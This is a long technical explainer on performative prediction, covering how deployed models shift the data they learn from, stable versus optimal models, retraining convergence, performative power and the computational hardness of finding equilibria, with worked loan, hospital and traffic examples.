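# Learners whose own parameters are part of the world they predict

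## How a deployed model changes the data it learns from

A bank that sets interest rates by forecasting defaults can change the defaults it forecasts. Its statistical model estimates each applicant's chance of default from their financial history. The bank charges higher rates to applicants with higher estimates, which makes their loans harder to repay, and some default who would have repaid at a lower rate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) built a branch of learning theory around cases like this one, and calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", performs an act instead of describing one.

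Experiments disagree about how much a higher interest rate increases defaults. *The Difficulties of Financial Inclusion via Large Banks* (Castellanos et al., 2019) studied a Mexican bank that randomly assigned 162,000 credit-card holders to annual rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent for 26 months, and found that the rate barely affected defaults. *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates* (Aydın, 2024), by contrast, analysed a randomised debt-relief programme and found that late payment responded most to a cut in the interest rate, even though that cut lowered borrowers' payments least. The mechanism in the bank example is therefore sound, but its strength probably depends a good deal on the borrowers and the contract.

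### From a fixed data source to a distribution map

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are its parameters, written together as θ. In a simple credit model they are the weights on income, past arrears and so on; in a large neural network there are billions of them. Each data point z pairs some features x (the applicant's history) with an outcome y (default or repayment). A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model with parameters θ did on z, for instance by the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The model's risk is its average loss on data from some distribution Q:

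Risk(θ, Q) = expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from Q

Ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known outcomes, assumes that the distribution D stays the same whichever model the bank picks. The task is then to find the θ with the smallest Risk(θ, D). The assumption is close to true for a rain forecast, which doesn't affect the rain, but it is false for the bank.

Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a distribution map, D(θ): a rule that gives, for any parameters θ, the distribution of data that appears once the model with those parameters is in use. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

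PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters now appear twice, once in the model being tested and once in the source of the test data. The usual theory fails because of the second appearance. The bank also does not normally know the map from θ to D(θ). It can observe D(θ) for models it has deployed, but has to guess it for the rest.

The map is deliberately simple. Its basic version has no memory, so deploying the same model on two dates gives the same distribution both times. The map also covers only changes the model causes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts these with an ageing population, which shifts a hospital's data whatever model the hospital uses.

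The map also does not specify how the model changes the data, and even in the bank example there are two mechanisms. Besides the effect of interest rates on repayment, Kehrenberg and colleagues point to customers who change their payment patterns because they know a model will score them. The bank could perhaps handle the interest-rate effect by forecasting default separately for each rate it might charge. Customers who adapt to the scoring rule are harder to deal with because they break the correlations the model relied on.

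In practice a bank may notice none of this. Its engineers see that the data have drifted and that the forecasts have got worse, so they fit the model again on recent data. This is retraining. In idealised form, if θₖ is the model now in use, then

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

Each new model is the best one for the data that its predecessor produced. Deploying it moves the data again.

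### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

A small made-up case shows where retraining can end up. Suppose that a bank lends to one group of similar borrowers, so that its whole model is a single number p, the forecast default rate, and suppose that the default rate that follows is

R(p) = 0.06 + 0.4p

because a higher forecast brings a higher interest rate. The bank starts with a forecast of 5 percent, and 8 percent default. It retrains and forecasts 8 percent; now 9.2 percent default. The next rounds give 9.68 and then about 9.87 percent, and the numbers creep up towards 10. At exactly 10 percent the process stops, since 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. A value that a function returns unchanged is a fixed point of the function. For a forecast, it means a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

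A model that retraining leaves unchanged need not have the lowest performative risk, even if its forecast is correct. With squared loss, the correct 10 percent forecast has a performative risk of 0.09. The 5 percent forecast is wrong, because 8 percent default, yet its performative risk is only about 0.075. Fewer defaults mean less random variation in outcomes, and this outweighs the forecast's error. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which reduces performative risk by fitting current data better, from steering, which reduces it by moving the data to where prediction is easier. The 5 percent forecast's advantage comes entirely from steering, since it would do slightly worse than the 10 percent forecast on the data the 10 percent forecast produces (0.0925 against 0.09).

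Economists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani responded with an analysis of price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon with one of election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (the underdog effect). Both papers concluded that a public forecast can still come true if the reaction to it is bounded and continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

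To prove this for one quantity, suppose forecasts and outcomes are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows forecast p. Since R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, the gap R(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. If R is continuous, the gap must be zero at some p, where R(p) = p. Simon illustrated this with a square and its diagonal. Any pencil line from the left side to the right side must touch the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several quantities at once.

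According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), these proofs were a basis for John Muth's 1961 work on rational expectations, the theory that people's forecasts agree with those of the relevant economic model. But Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to compute the correct forecast a forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, so the forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, went further and showed that, in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

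Assuming continuity also rules out some realistic cases. If school counsellors give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, a tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a student gets that help. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example with no fixed point. An event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if the forecast is higher, so every forecast is off by one percentage point.

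Perdomo's remedy is to randomise the forecast. For example, the forecaster can toss a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.502. The forecasts then average 0.501, and so does the frequency of the event. Checking each forecast separately would still reveal the one-point errors, but a test that varies smoothly with the forecast barely distinguishes the two. Randomising works in general when predictions affect outcomes but not features. The forecaster runs an algorithm that corrects itself after each observed outcome, keeps every predictor the algorithm has produced, and picks one at random for each new case. After n cases, the remaining error is of the order of 1/√n on any finite list of tests that vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster never needs to know R, which largely answers Palacio-Vera's complaint.

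The same example shows that such accuracy can be of little use. The randomised forecast has a squared error of about 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50 percent. Announcing 0 would make the event almost never happen, and announcing 1 would make it happen 99 percent of the time. Either would reduce the squared error to 0.01, but if the event is a default, borrowers will care very much which of the two the bank picks.

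*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost surely not a fixed point. A forecaster who could announce a self-consistent forecast may therefore score better by announcing something else.

### Three routes from parameters to the world

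In the bank's case, people react to a model's outputs or to decisions based on them. Drivers do the same when a navigation service sends so many of them down the fastest road that it stops being the fastest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast machine learning with the economics of 1954, where a single central forecast moved the whole economy. In machine learning, each prediction concerns a particular person or road, and features can shift as well as outcomes. For example, Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books because a model of student success counts the books in the home.

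Sometimes the environment responds to the policy itself, the rule that sets how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In a trial, a car drives cautiously on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers do not know which kind of day it is. Caution may well come out ahead, with fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But if thousands of cars are then deployed that are always cautious, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, so journeys take much longer than in the trial and part of the safety benefit disappears. The same careful manoeuvre has different results in the two cases because other drivers respond to how likely the car is to drive aggressively.

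The last way a model can affect its own data doesn't require anyone to see its predictions. An agent that plans ahead has to predict its own later actions, and if its training continues, it may also have to predict its own later weights. Changing its parameters then changes both its forecast and part of what it is forecasting. A memoryless map D(θ) can't fully describe this, because the future depends on the update rule as well as the current parameters.

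A test environment from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) falls between these last two cases. After each action, the environment simulates the agent on an altered history in which every past reward was zero. If the simulated agent takes the same action as the real one, the real agent receives a reward of +1, and otherwise −1. The reward therefore depends on the agent's policy, including what the policy would do in a situation that never arose. To score well, the agent must work out what it would have done in that situation. If it starts to ignore rewards because doing so raises its score, it is unclear whether it is really ignoring them.

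### Accurate, acceptable, exploitable

The system reaches an equilibrium when the model and the world stop changing each other, or when the learner settles on a policy. Three questions apply to any such equilibrium, and a good answer to one does not settle the others. Are the predictions accurate once the model is deployed? Is the outcome acceptable to the people it affects? Can an outsider who knows the learning or decision rule systematically gain at the learner's expense?

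van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, construct a medical case in which the predictions hold up and the patients suffer. A hospital has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves treatment for patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. Unfortunately it is the fast-growing tumours that respond better to radiotherapy. Patients with slow tumours fare as before, patients with fast tumours die sooner, and the gap between the groups widens. The model therefore separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as it did before. A hospital that monitored only this measure would count the deployment as a success.

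Retraining does not solve this problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical in which doctors withhold ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted survival is below 10 percent. Stem-cell transplant recipients fall into that group. If ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital's data would not show it, because none of them would be on the machine.

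A prediction can turn out wrong because acting on it prevented a bad outcome. Fybish and Susnjak discuss models that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital after discharge. If a high score triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, the prediction counts as an error. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions because it has changed nothing.

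A learner can predict accurately and still be exploited. A fleet of cautious cars might predict other drivers well, including when they will cut in, and bring its passengers home late but unhurt, which many passengers would accept. But anyone who knows that the cars always yield can take the right of way from them every day, and more accurate predictions of when this will happen do not by themselves lead the cars to stop yielding.

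## Stable models and optimal models are different things

In the bank's one-number model, the 10 percent forecast that retraining settled on was stable without being optimal. To define these two words exactly, Perdomo and colleagues test one model on the data that another model produces. If the bank deploys the model with parameters φ and scores a model θ on the data that follow, the average loss is the decoupled performative risk:

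DPR(φ, θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ))

If θ and φ are the same model, this is simply its performative risk.

A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model beats it on the data its own deployment produces:

DPR(θₛ, θₛ) ≤ DPR(θₛ, θ) for every θ

Retraining on those data returns θₛ. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, where each rival faces the data that the rival's own deployment would produce:

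DPR(θₒ, θₒ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every θ

By definition, the optimal model θₒ never has a higher performative risk than the stable model θₛ. If deployment doesn't change the data, both definitions describe the model sought in ordinary supervised learning. In general, though, a model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell as a story about loans. Suppose that half of all applicants are financially strong (x = +1) and half are weak (x = −1). The lender's model has one parameter, θ, and forecasts that an applicant will repay with probability 0.5 + θx. The true probability is

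0.5 + μx + εθx

μ sets the difference that exists regardless of the model, and ε is the strength of the performative effect. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, strong applicants repay 70 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent when θ = 0. A larger θ widens the gap between their repayment rates.

If an event has probability q and the forecast is f, the expected squared loss is q(1 − q) + (q − f)². The first term is the randomness of the outcome, which no forecast can remove, and the second is the forecast's own error. Now let the lender deploy φ, and write m = μ + εφ for the distance between the true probability and one half. Both groups give the same loss, so

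DPR(φ, θ) = (0.25 − m²) + (m − θ)² = 0.25 − 2mθ + θ²

With φ fixed, the best θ on the resulting data is m = μ + εφ. The model is stable when this θ equals the φ already in use. Then θ = μ + εθ, which gives θₛ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267.

Setting φ equal to θ before minimising gives the performative risk, 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², or 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ² with these numbers. The optimal model, θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4, minimises this risk.

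| Model | Forecast for strong applicants | True repayment rate | Randomness | Forecast error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, θ = 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model overstates the strong applicants' chances by ten percentage points but still has the lower risk, because an outcome that happens 80 percent of the time is less random than one that happens 76.7 percent of the time. On the stable model's data, the optimal model would have a risk of 0.197, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, so its advantage comes entirely from changing the data.

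Ordinary retraining would remove that advantage. On the optimal model's data, the best parameter is 0.3, with a risk of 0.160, which an engineer would see as an improvement on the optimal model's 0.170. But once the lender deploys the new model, the strong applicants' repayment rate falls to 77.5 percent and the risk rises to 0.175. Further rounds of retraining lower the parameter towards 0.267.

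The choice of model affects how often applicants repay as well as how accurate the predictions are. Weak applicants repay 20 percent of the time under the optimal model and 23.3 percent under the stable one, so the optimal model gives the lender more predictable outcomes partly by making weak borrowers default more often. The stable model also lowers their repayment rate, which was originally 30 percent, although nobody aimed at that result.

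### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model lie close together under three conditions:

- The distribution map has sensitivity ε. That is, the distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε times the distance between θ and φ. The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
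- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters with constant γ, so that moving a distance d away from the best model on any fixed data raises the loss by at least γd²/2.
- The loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in a data point.

Then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

distance between θₛ and θₒ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Let d be the distance between the stable model θₛ and the optimal model θₒ. Since θₛ is the best model on its own data, θₒ's loss on that data is higher by at least γd²/2. But θₒ's performative risk, which is its loss on its own data, is no higher than θₛ's. So θₒ's loss must be at least γd²/2 lower on its own data than on θₛ's data. The two sets of data are at most εd apart, so the loss can differ between them by at most Lεd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ. In the loan example, if forecasts stay between 0 and 1, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the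 bound is 0.25. The actual distance is 0.133.

The bound is reassuring when L is small, but it can also be uninformative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. In a version with convenient numbers, deploying θ makes every data point equal to 0.75θ, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, and θ can lie anywhere between −10 and 10. The performative risk is then −0.25θ². Retraining multiplies the parameter by 0.75 each time, so it approaches 0, the one stable point. A learner that starts at 10 has a risk of −25, which rises to about −14 after one round and −8 after two, and approaches 0, the highest possible value. Yet each round lowers the loss on the data used for retraining. The distance bound is 15 here, which rules nothing out because no model is more than 10 away from the stable one. Widening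 the range of θ can make the gap in risk between the stable and optimal models arbitrarily large.

Linear losses of this kind are rather artificial, but Miller and colleagues also give more natural examples. In one, the outcome's average always equals the model's forecast, while its spread grows with the forecast. Every model is then stable, so stability cannot be used to choose between them. The accurate but uninformative forecasts that Perdomo constructs can also have the highest performative risk in the comparison class.

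Optimal models can also forecast badly. In another example from Miller and colleagues, outcomes have a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of εθ, where θ is the forecast. The stable forecast is μ, the true mean, while the optimal forecast is μ/(1 + ε²). If the mean is 10 and ε is 1, a forecast of 5 gives the lowest squared loss, because halving the forecast halves the spread.

### Which of the two to want

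Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and can't tell whether their opinion would hold up elsewhere. They want a learner to anticipate its effect on the data and minimise performative risk directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise think an institution usually wants the lowest performative risk in the end, and they treat stability mainly as an easier substitute.

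Stability has practical advantages. An institution can check for it by fitting the best model to current data and seeing whether that model does any better than the one in use. It can't check optimality this way, because current data don't show how other models would perform once deployed. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, also value stability because it ends the cycle in which a learner keeps updating its model in response to changes the last update caused. And a stable model fits current data as well as any other in its class, though that fit may still be poor if the class is too simple.

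The main objection to optimality is that when the loss counts only prediction error, it rewards making people easier to predict, regardless of how that affects them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the example of a video platform that could recommend addictive content, or favour creators whose videos are all alike, because the resulting viewing is easier to predict and to sell.

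Miller and colleagues suggest including the harm in the loss as a partial answer. A lender could add a penalty for a high default rate and then minimise the total. In the loan example, if the lender adds 0.4 times the gap between the two groups' repayment rates, the optimal parameter drops from 0.4 to 0.2, below the stable parameter of 0.267. The penalty does not affect retraining, because on any fixed data it is the same for every model. The stable parameter therefore stays the same however large the lender makes the penalty.

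A learner that only retrains isn't optimised to steer people, but for the same reason it can't steer them away from harm. The radiotherapy model's predictions, for example, stayed accurate while patients died sooner. Optimising performative risk can account for such harm, but only if whoever writes the loss includes it. The case for optimality is therefore much stronger when the people affected have some say over the loss.

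### Measuring the power to steer

How much an institution stands to gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its participants' data by any action open to it:

P = maximum over actions f of the average, over participants u, of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is participant u's data now, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f, such as deploying a different ranking algorithm. The investigator chooses how to measure the distance between the two. A study of the burden on video creators could use the cost of changing a video, and a study of harm to viewers could use the change in hours spent on a certain kind of content.

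A firm's performative power P limits how much it can gain by steering people. If the firm fits the best model to data from an earlier deployment, its performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most 4LP, where L is again the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing from trying to steer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price. A firm with the power to move people can still gain little if moving them barely reduces its loss. In the loan example, a lender already using the stable model has performative power of about 0.067, so the bound allows a gain of up to 0.27, but switching to the optimal model gains only 0.009.

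Competition reduces this power. In an idealised market where many firms share the same loss and each serves an equal share of the population, Hardt and colleagues show that the equilibrium approaches a stable point as the number of firms grows, because no single firm can move the data enough to make steering worthwhile. If the firms collude, they regain a monopolist's power and all choose the optimal model. In a separate model, competition between just two firms reduces each one's power to zero if they offer perfect substitutes and customers always pick the better offer. Few digital platforms are perfect substitutes, so this result is best read as a limiting case.

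A regulator can estimate the measure without first defining the market or knowing the firm's objective. Hardt and colleagues propose doing this with experiments on display position. If swapping the top two items in a list changes what people click, the size of that effect gives a lower bound on the platform's power, provided that what one viewer sees doesn't influence what another consumes.

An institution can gain even more if people respond to a model it doesn't use. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study this case by minimising the decoupled risk over both the published model and the model that makes the decisions. In the loan example, a lender could publish θ = 0.5, which treats strong applicants as certain to repay and weak ones as certain to default, while privately using θ = 0.325. Its private forecasts would be exactly right, and its risk would be 0.144, below the honest optimum of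 0.170. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also let institutions account for the reputational damage from deceiving users, and find that this self-imposed restraint does not protect users adequately.

### What it takes to find an optimum

Retraining ignores how changing θ shifts the data distribution. To account for this shift, a learner needs some knowledge of the distribution map.

The most direct method is to deploy slightly altered models, see which have lower risk, and move in that direction. This works reliably if the performative risk is convex, so that its graph has a single valley. Miller and colleagues prove convexity when the sensitivity is at most γ/(2β), where β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and the distribution map meets a condition on how it blends between models. The method is slow, because getting within Δ of the lowest risk takes on the order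 of d²/Δ² samples for a model with d parameters.

A learner that knows the general form of the distribution map can do much better. If the lender knew that repayment rates were linear in θ, it could deploy θ = 0 and θ = 0.4, observe that strong applicants repay 70 and then 80 percent of the time, infer that ε is 0.25, and calculate the optimum. Miller and colleagues' two-stage method does this for many parameters, and needs on the order of d/Δ samples when the data have about as many dimensions as the model. In their simulation of loan applicants who adjust their features, it converged after a few thousand samples, while the direct method had not fully converged after a million.

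If the performative risk has several local minima, the learner has to explore more widely, but it doesn't have to deploy every model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an approach that scores untested models on data from deployed ones. A model's performative risk differs from this score by at most Lε times its distance from the deployed model. A lender using θ = 0.267 can rule out θ = 0 without deploying it, because its risk would be at least 0.183, which is worse than the lender's current 0.179. The lender needs an upper bound on the sensitivity ε to do this.

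Learning the map from past records is hard if every record comes from one fixed model, because the applicant's features then entirely determine the forecast, and we can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features. Some randomness in past forecasts solves this. In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe methods that guard against a wrong guess about the map by minimising the worst risk over a range of similar maps. They point out that most experiments still add a simulated reaction to an existing dataset, since a bank might wait years for its customers to adjust their finances. How well these methods would find an optimum in a real population is therefore largely unknown.

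*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) avoids much of this search by changing both the forecast and how it is scored. The forecaster predicts the outcome separately for each action a decision-maker might take, as the bank could for each interest rate. The score is the gap between these forecasts and the true probabilities, so the randomness of the outcome no longer counts. One round of retraining then gives a model that is both stable and optimal under that score. Even in the loan example, where forecasts are not conditional on actions, this score would be a perfect zero for the stable model, and the lender would have no reason to prefer a forecast of 0.9.

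## When a stable model exists and whether retraining finds it

Retraining took the bank's forecast from 5 percent to almost 10 percent in four rounds. Whether retraining settles in general depends largely on the sensitivity ε of the distribution map, which limits how far the data can move, in earth mover's distance, per unit change in the parameters. Suppose a new loan model causes defaults among 5 percent of applicants, all of whom would otherwise have repaid. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, then 0.05 of the probability moves a distance of 1, so the earth mover's distance is 0.05.

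In the bank's one-number model, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the default rate by four points, so the sensitivity is 0.4. Some maps have no finite sensitivity. One example is the map for a school that helps only students on one side of a cutoff, when many students have the same score right at the cutoff.

### Why weak reactions make retraining converge

Write G(θ) for the model that retraining returns when θ is in use. Suppose that the loss is strongly convex with constant γ, as in the distance bound between stable and optimal models. Suppose also that its gradient, meaning its slope as the parameters vary, changes by at most β for each unit of change in a data point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for any two models θ and φ,

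distance between G(θ) and G(φ) ≤ ρ × distance between θ and φ, where ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, which is the only stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

The proof compares two rounds of retraining. If the model in use changes from θ to φ, a distance d, the data move by at most εd. G(θ) minimizes the average loss on the old data, so the slope there is zero. On the new data, the slope at G(θ) is at most βεd. Strong convexity means the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the new minimum, G(φ), is at most βεd/γ from G(θ).

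With squared loss, the bank has β = γ = 2, so ρ is 0.4. Its successive forecasts were 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.32 percentage points short of the stable 10 percent, each gap 0.4 times the one before. At that rate, the gap shrinks a hundredfold in about five rounds. With ρ = 0.99, it would take about 460. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), ρ also determines whether an institution can put valid error margins around its forecasts at the equilibrium.

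*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a traffic example in which forecasting a longer trip makes the actual trip shorter. In a version with made-up numbers, a route takes 20 minutes on a dry day and rain adds 10, but each minute the forecast rises above 20 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by ε minutes. If ε is 0.5, a rainy-day forecast of 30 minutes leads to a trip of 25. The retrained model then forecasts 25, and the trip takes 27.5. Later forecasts alternate between too high and too low, by less each time, and settle at about 26.7. If ε is 1, a forecast of 30 leads to a trip of 20, and a forecast of 20 leads to a trip of 30. Retraining then alternates between the two forever, although a forecast of 25 would be exactly right.

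So retraining can fail as soon as ρ reaches 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can also fail if the loss isn't strongly convex, however weak the reaction. For example, suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θy, and the outcome y is ε times the deployed θ. The only stable model is 0, but from any other starting point retraining moves the model to −1 or 1 and then alternates between the two, even if ε is one millionth.

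An institution can lower ρ by penalizing large parameters, which raises γ. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that this may eliminate desirable equilibria. If the bank added the square of its forecast to the loss, ρ would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, but its stable forecast would be a default rate of 3.75 percent, half the actual rate of 7.5 percent.

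The condition ρ < 1 guarantees convergence but isn't always necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a credit-scoring simulation with real applicant records and a simulated reaction, in which ρ was around 10,000. Full retraining still converged, and they used the result as their benchmark. The theorem must hold even for the worst population consistent with a given ε, and the simulated applicants were evidently far from that case.

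### Retraining on limited data

A real institution retrains on a sample from D(θ) rather than the full distribution, so each round introduces a small error. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which studies several learners retraining at once, bounds the accumulated error. If the error in each round is at most η and the contraction factor is α, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of the equilibrium. This bound is about 1.7η when α = 0.4 and 100η when α = 0.99.

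The institution must also decide how much data to collect before it deploys an updated model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare greedy deployment, which deploys after every data point, with lazy deployment, which makes many updates between deployments. Both converge when ρ is below 1. The greedy method's expected squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, but the curvature γ in the usual formula shrinks to γ − εβ, so progress is very slow when ρ is close to 1. The lazy method needs fewer deployments but more data for each.

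The greedy and lazy methods were both tested on estimating the mean of a bell curve that shifts with the published estimate. The mean is 10 + εθ when the estimate is θ, so the stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5 for ε = 0.2 and 100 for ε = 0.9. The greedy method did better when ε was small, and the lazy method did better when ε was large.

### A case with no stable model

A stable model can exist even when ρ is 1 or more. Perdomo and colleagues prove that there is at least one if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded and convex set. The result depends on continuity, as did the 1950s results on public forecasts.

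Without continuity, there may be no stable model at all. An example from Perdomo and colleagues can be pictured as a school whose students are all alike, so its model is one number θ between 0 and 1, the predicted risk of dropping out. If θ exceeds 1/2, the students get help that always works, and nobody drops out (outcome 0). Otherwise they get no help, and everyone drops out (outcome 1). With squared loss, the best forecast on the resulting data is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A school that forecasts 0 sees everyone drop out and retrains to 1. It then helps everyone, sees nobody drop out, and retrains to 0. This cycle never ends. Forecasts between 0 and 1 aren't stable either, because the best forecast on the data they produce is always 0 or 1.

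The example does have a performatively optimal model, which forecasts exactly 1/2. Its loss is 0.25, and every other forecast has a higher loss. But at 1/2 no student gets help and all of them drop out, whereas a forecast of 0.52 would keep them all enrolled, with a loss of 0.27.

### Why a stable model can be hard to find

When the map is continuous but ρ is above 1, a stable model exists but is hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete.

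PPAD (polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs) is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. In the defining problem, a short program describes an enormous network of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist. Following the arrows could take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a method that is reliably fast. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

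The proof hides a hard fixed-point problem inside a population. Let T be any continuous function whose fixed point is hard to find, and suppose that people react so that retraining turns θ into

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

This moves θ a small fraction λ of the way towards T(θ), and it leaves θ unchanged only if T does, so finding a stable model means finding a fixed point of T. Because each step is small, ρ exceeds 1 only slightly. Detecting that such small steps have stopped takes more precision, so the problem becomes hard at an excess over 1 that is proportional to the accuracy required. The result holds even for squared loss and a population whose reaction is linear in the parameters, apart from the limits on their range.

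Better algorithms than retraining help only when ρ is close to the threshold. At ρ = 1, Halpern iteration finds an approximately stable model by blending each retrained model with the original one, giving the original less weight over time. In the traffic example, its first step blends 30 and 20 equally and reaches the correct 25, though later steps move slightly away before returning. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a fast method that reaches an accuracy of δ as long as ρ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly δ⁴. They also point to a slower method by Diakonikolas, which tolerates an excess proportional to δ and has a running time that grows as a power of 1/δ. They prove that once the excess is a larger multiple of δ, any method that learns about the population only from the models that retraining returns may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.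 The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but they concern populations built to be difficult and don't show how hard real ones are. If a bank's model is a single number and the reaction to it is continuous, the bank can always find a stable forecast by repeatedly halving the range. The credit simulation also converged far above the threshold.

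### Stable mixtures and regret

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the institution choose its model at random. A mixture μ, which gives each model a probability, is stable if no fixed model θ′ would have done better on the data that the mixture produces:

average over θ in μ of DPR(θ, θ) ≤ average over θ in μ of DPR(θ, θ′), for every θ′

People react to whichever model the institution draws from the mixture, while the alternative model θ′ must stay the same across all draws. The mixture's stability gap is the amount by which the best such alternative outperforms it.

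Such mixtures come from online learning, the theory of learners that decide again and again as data arrive. In each round t the learner deploys θₜ, one data point zₜ arrives from D(θₜ), and the learner updates. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the single model that looks best in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − minimum over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

A no-regret algorithm keeps this total growing more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero, even if an adversary picks each data point after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an institution runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm and then draws uniformly from the T models it deployed, the mixture's expected stability gap is at most Regret(T)/T. They assume the loss is bounded and make no assumptions about the distribution map.

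The proof is short:

1. Fix a rival θ′. Its advantage over the mixture is the average, over the T rounds, of how much better it does than θₜ in expectation on D(θₜ).
2. Replace each expectation with the result on the data point zₜ that actually arrived. The learner had settled on θₜ before zₜ was drawn, so the error from this replacement averages zero in every round, whatever happened earlier. A sequence of errors like this is called a martingale difference sequence, and its expected sum is zero.
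3. What remains is the rival's average advantage on the observed data, which is at most Regret(T)/T by the definition of regret.

A population that reacts to the model is never worse than an adversary that sees it, so ordinary regret bounds carry over unchanged.

| Loss | Learning rule | Stability gap after T rounds |
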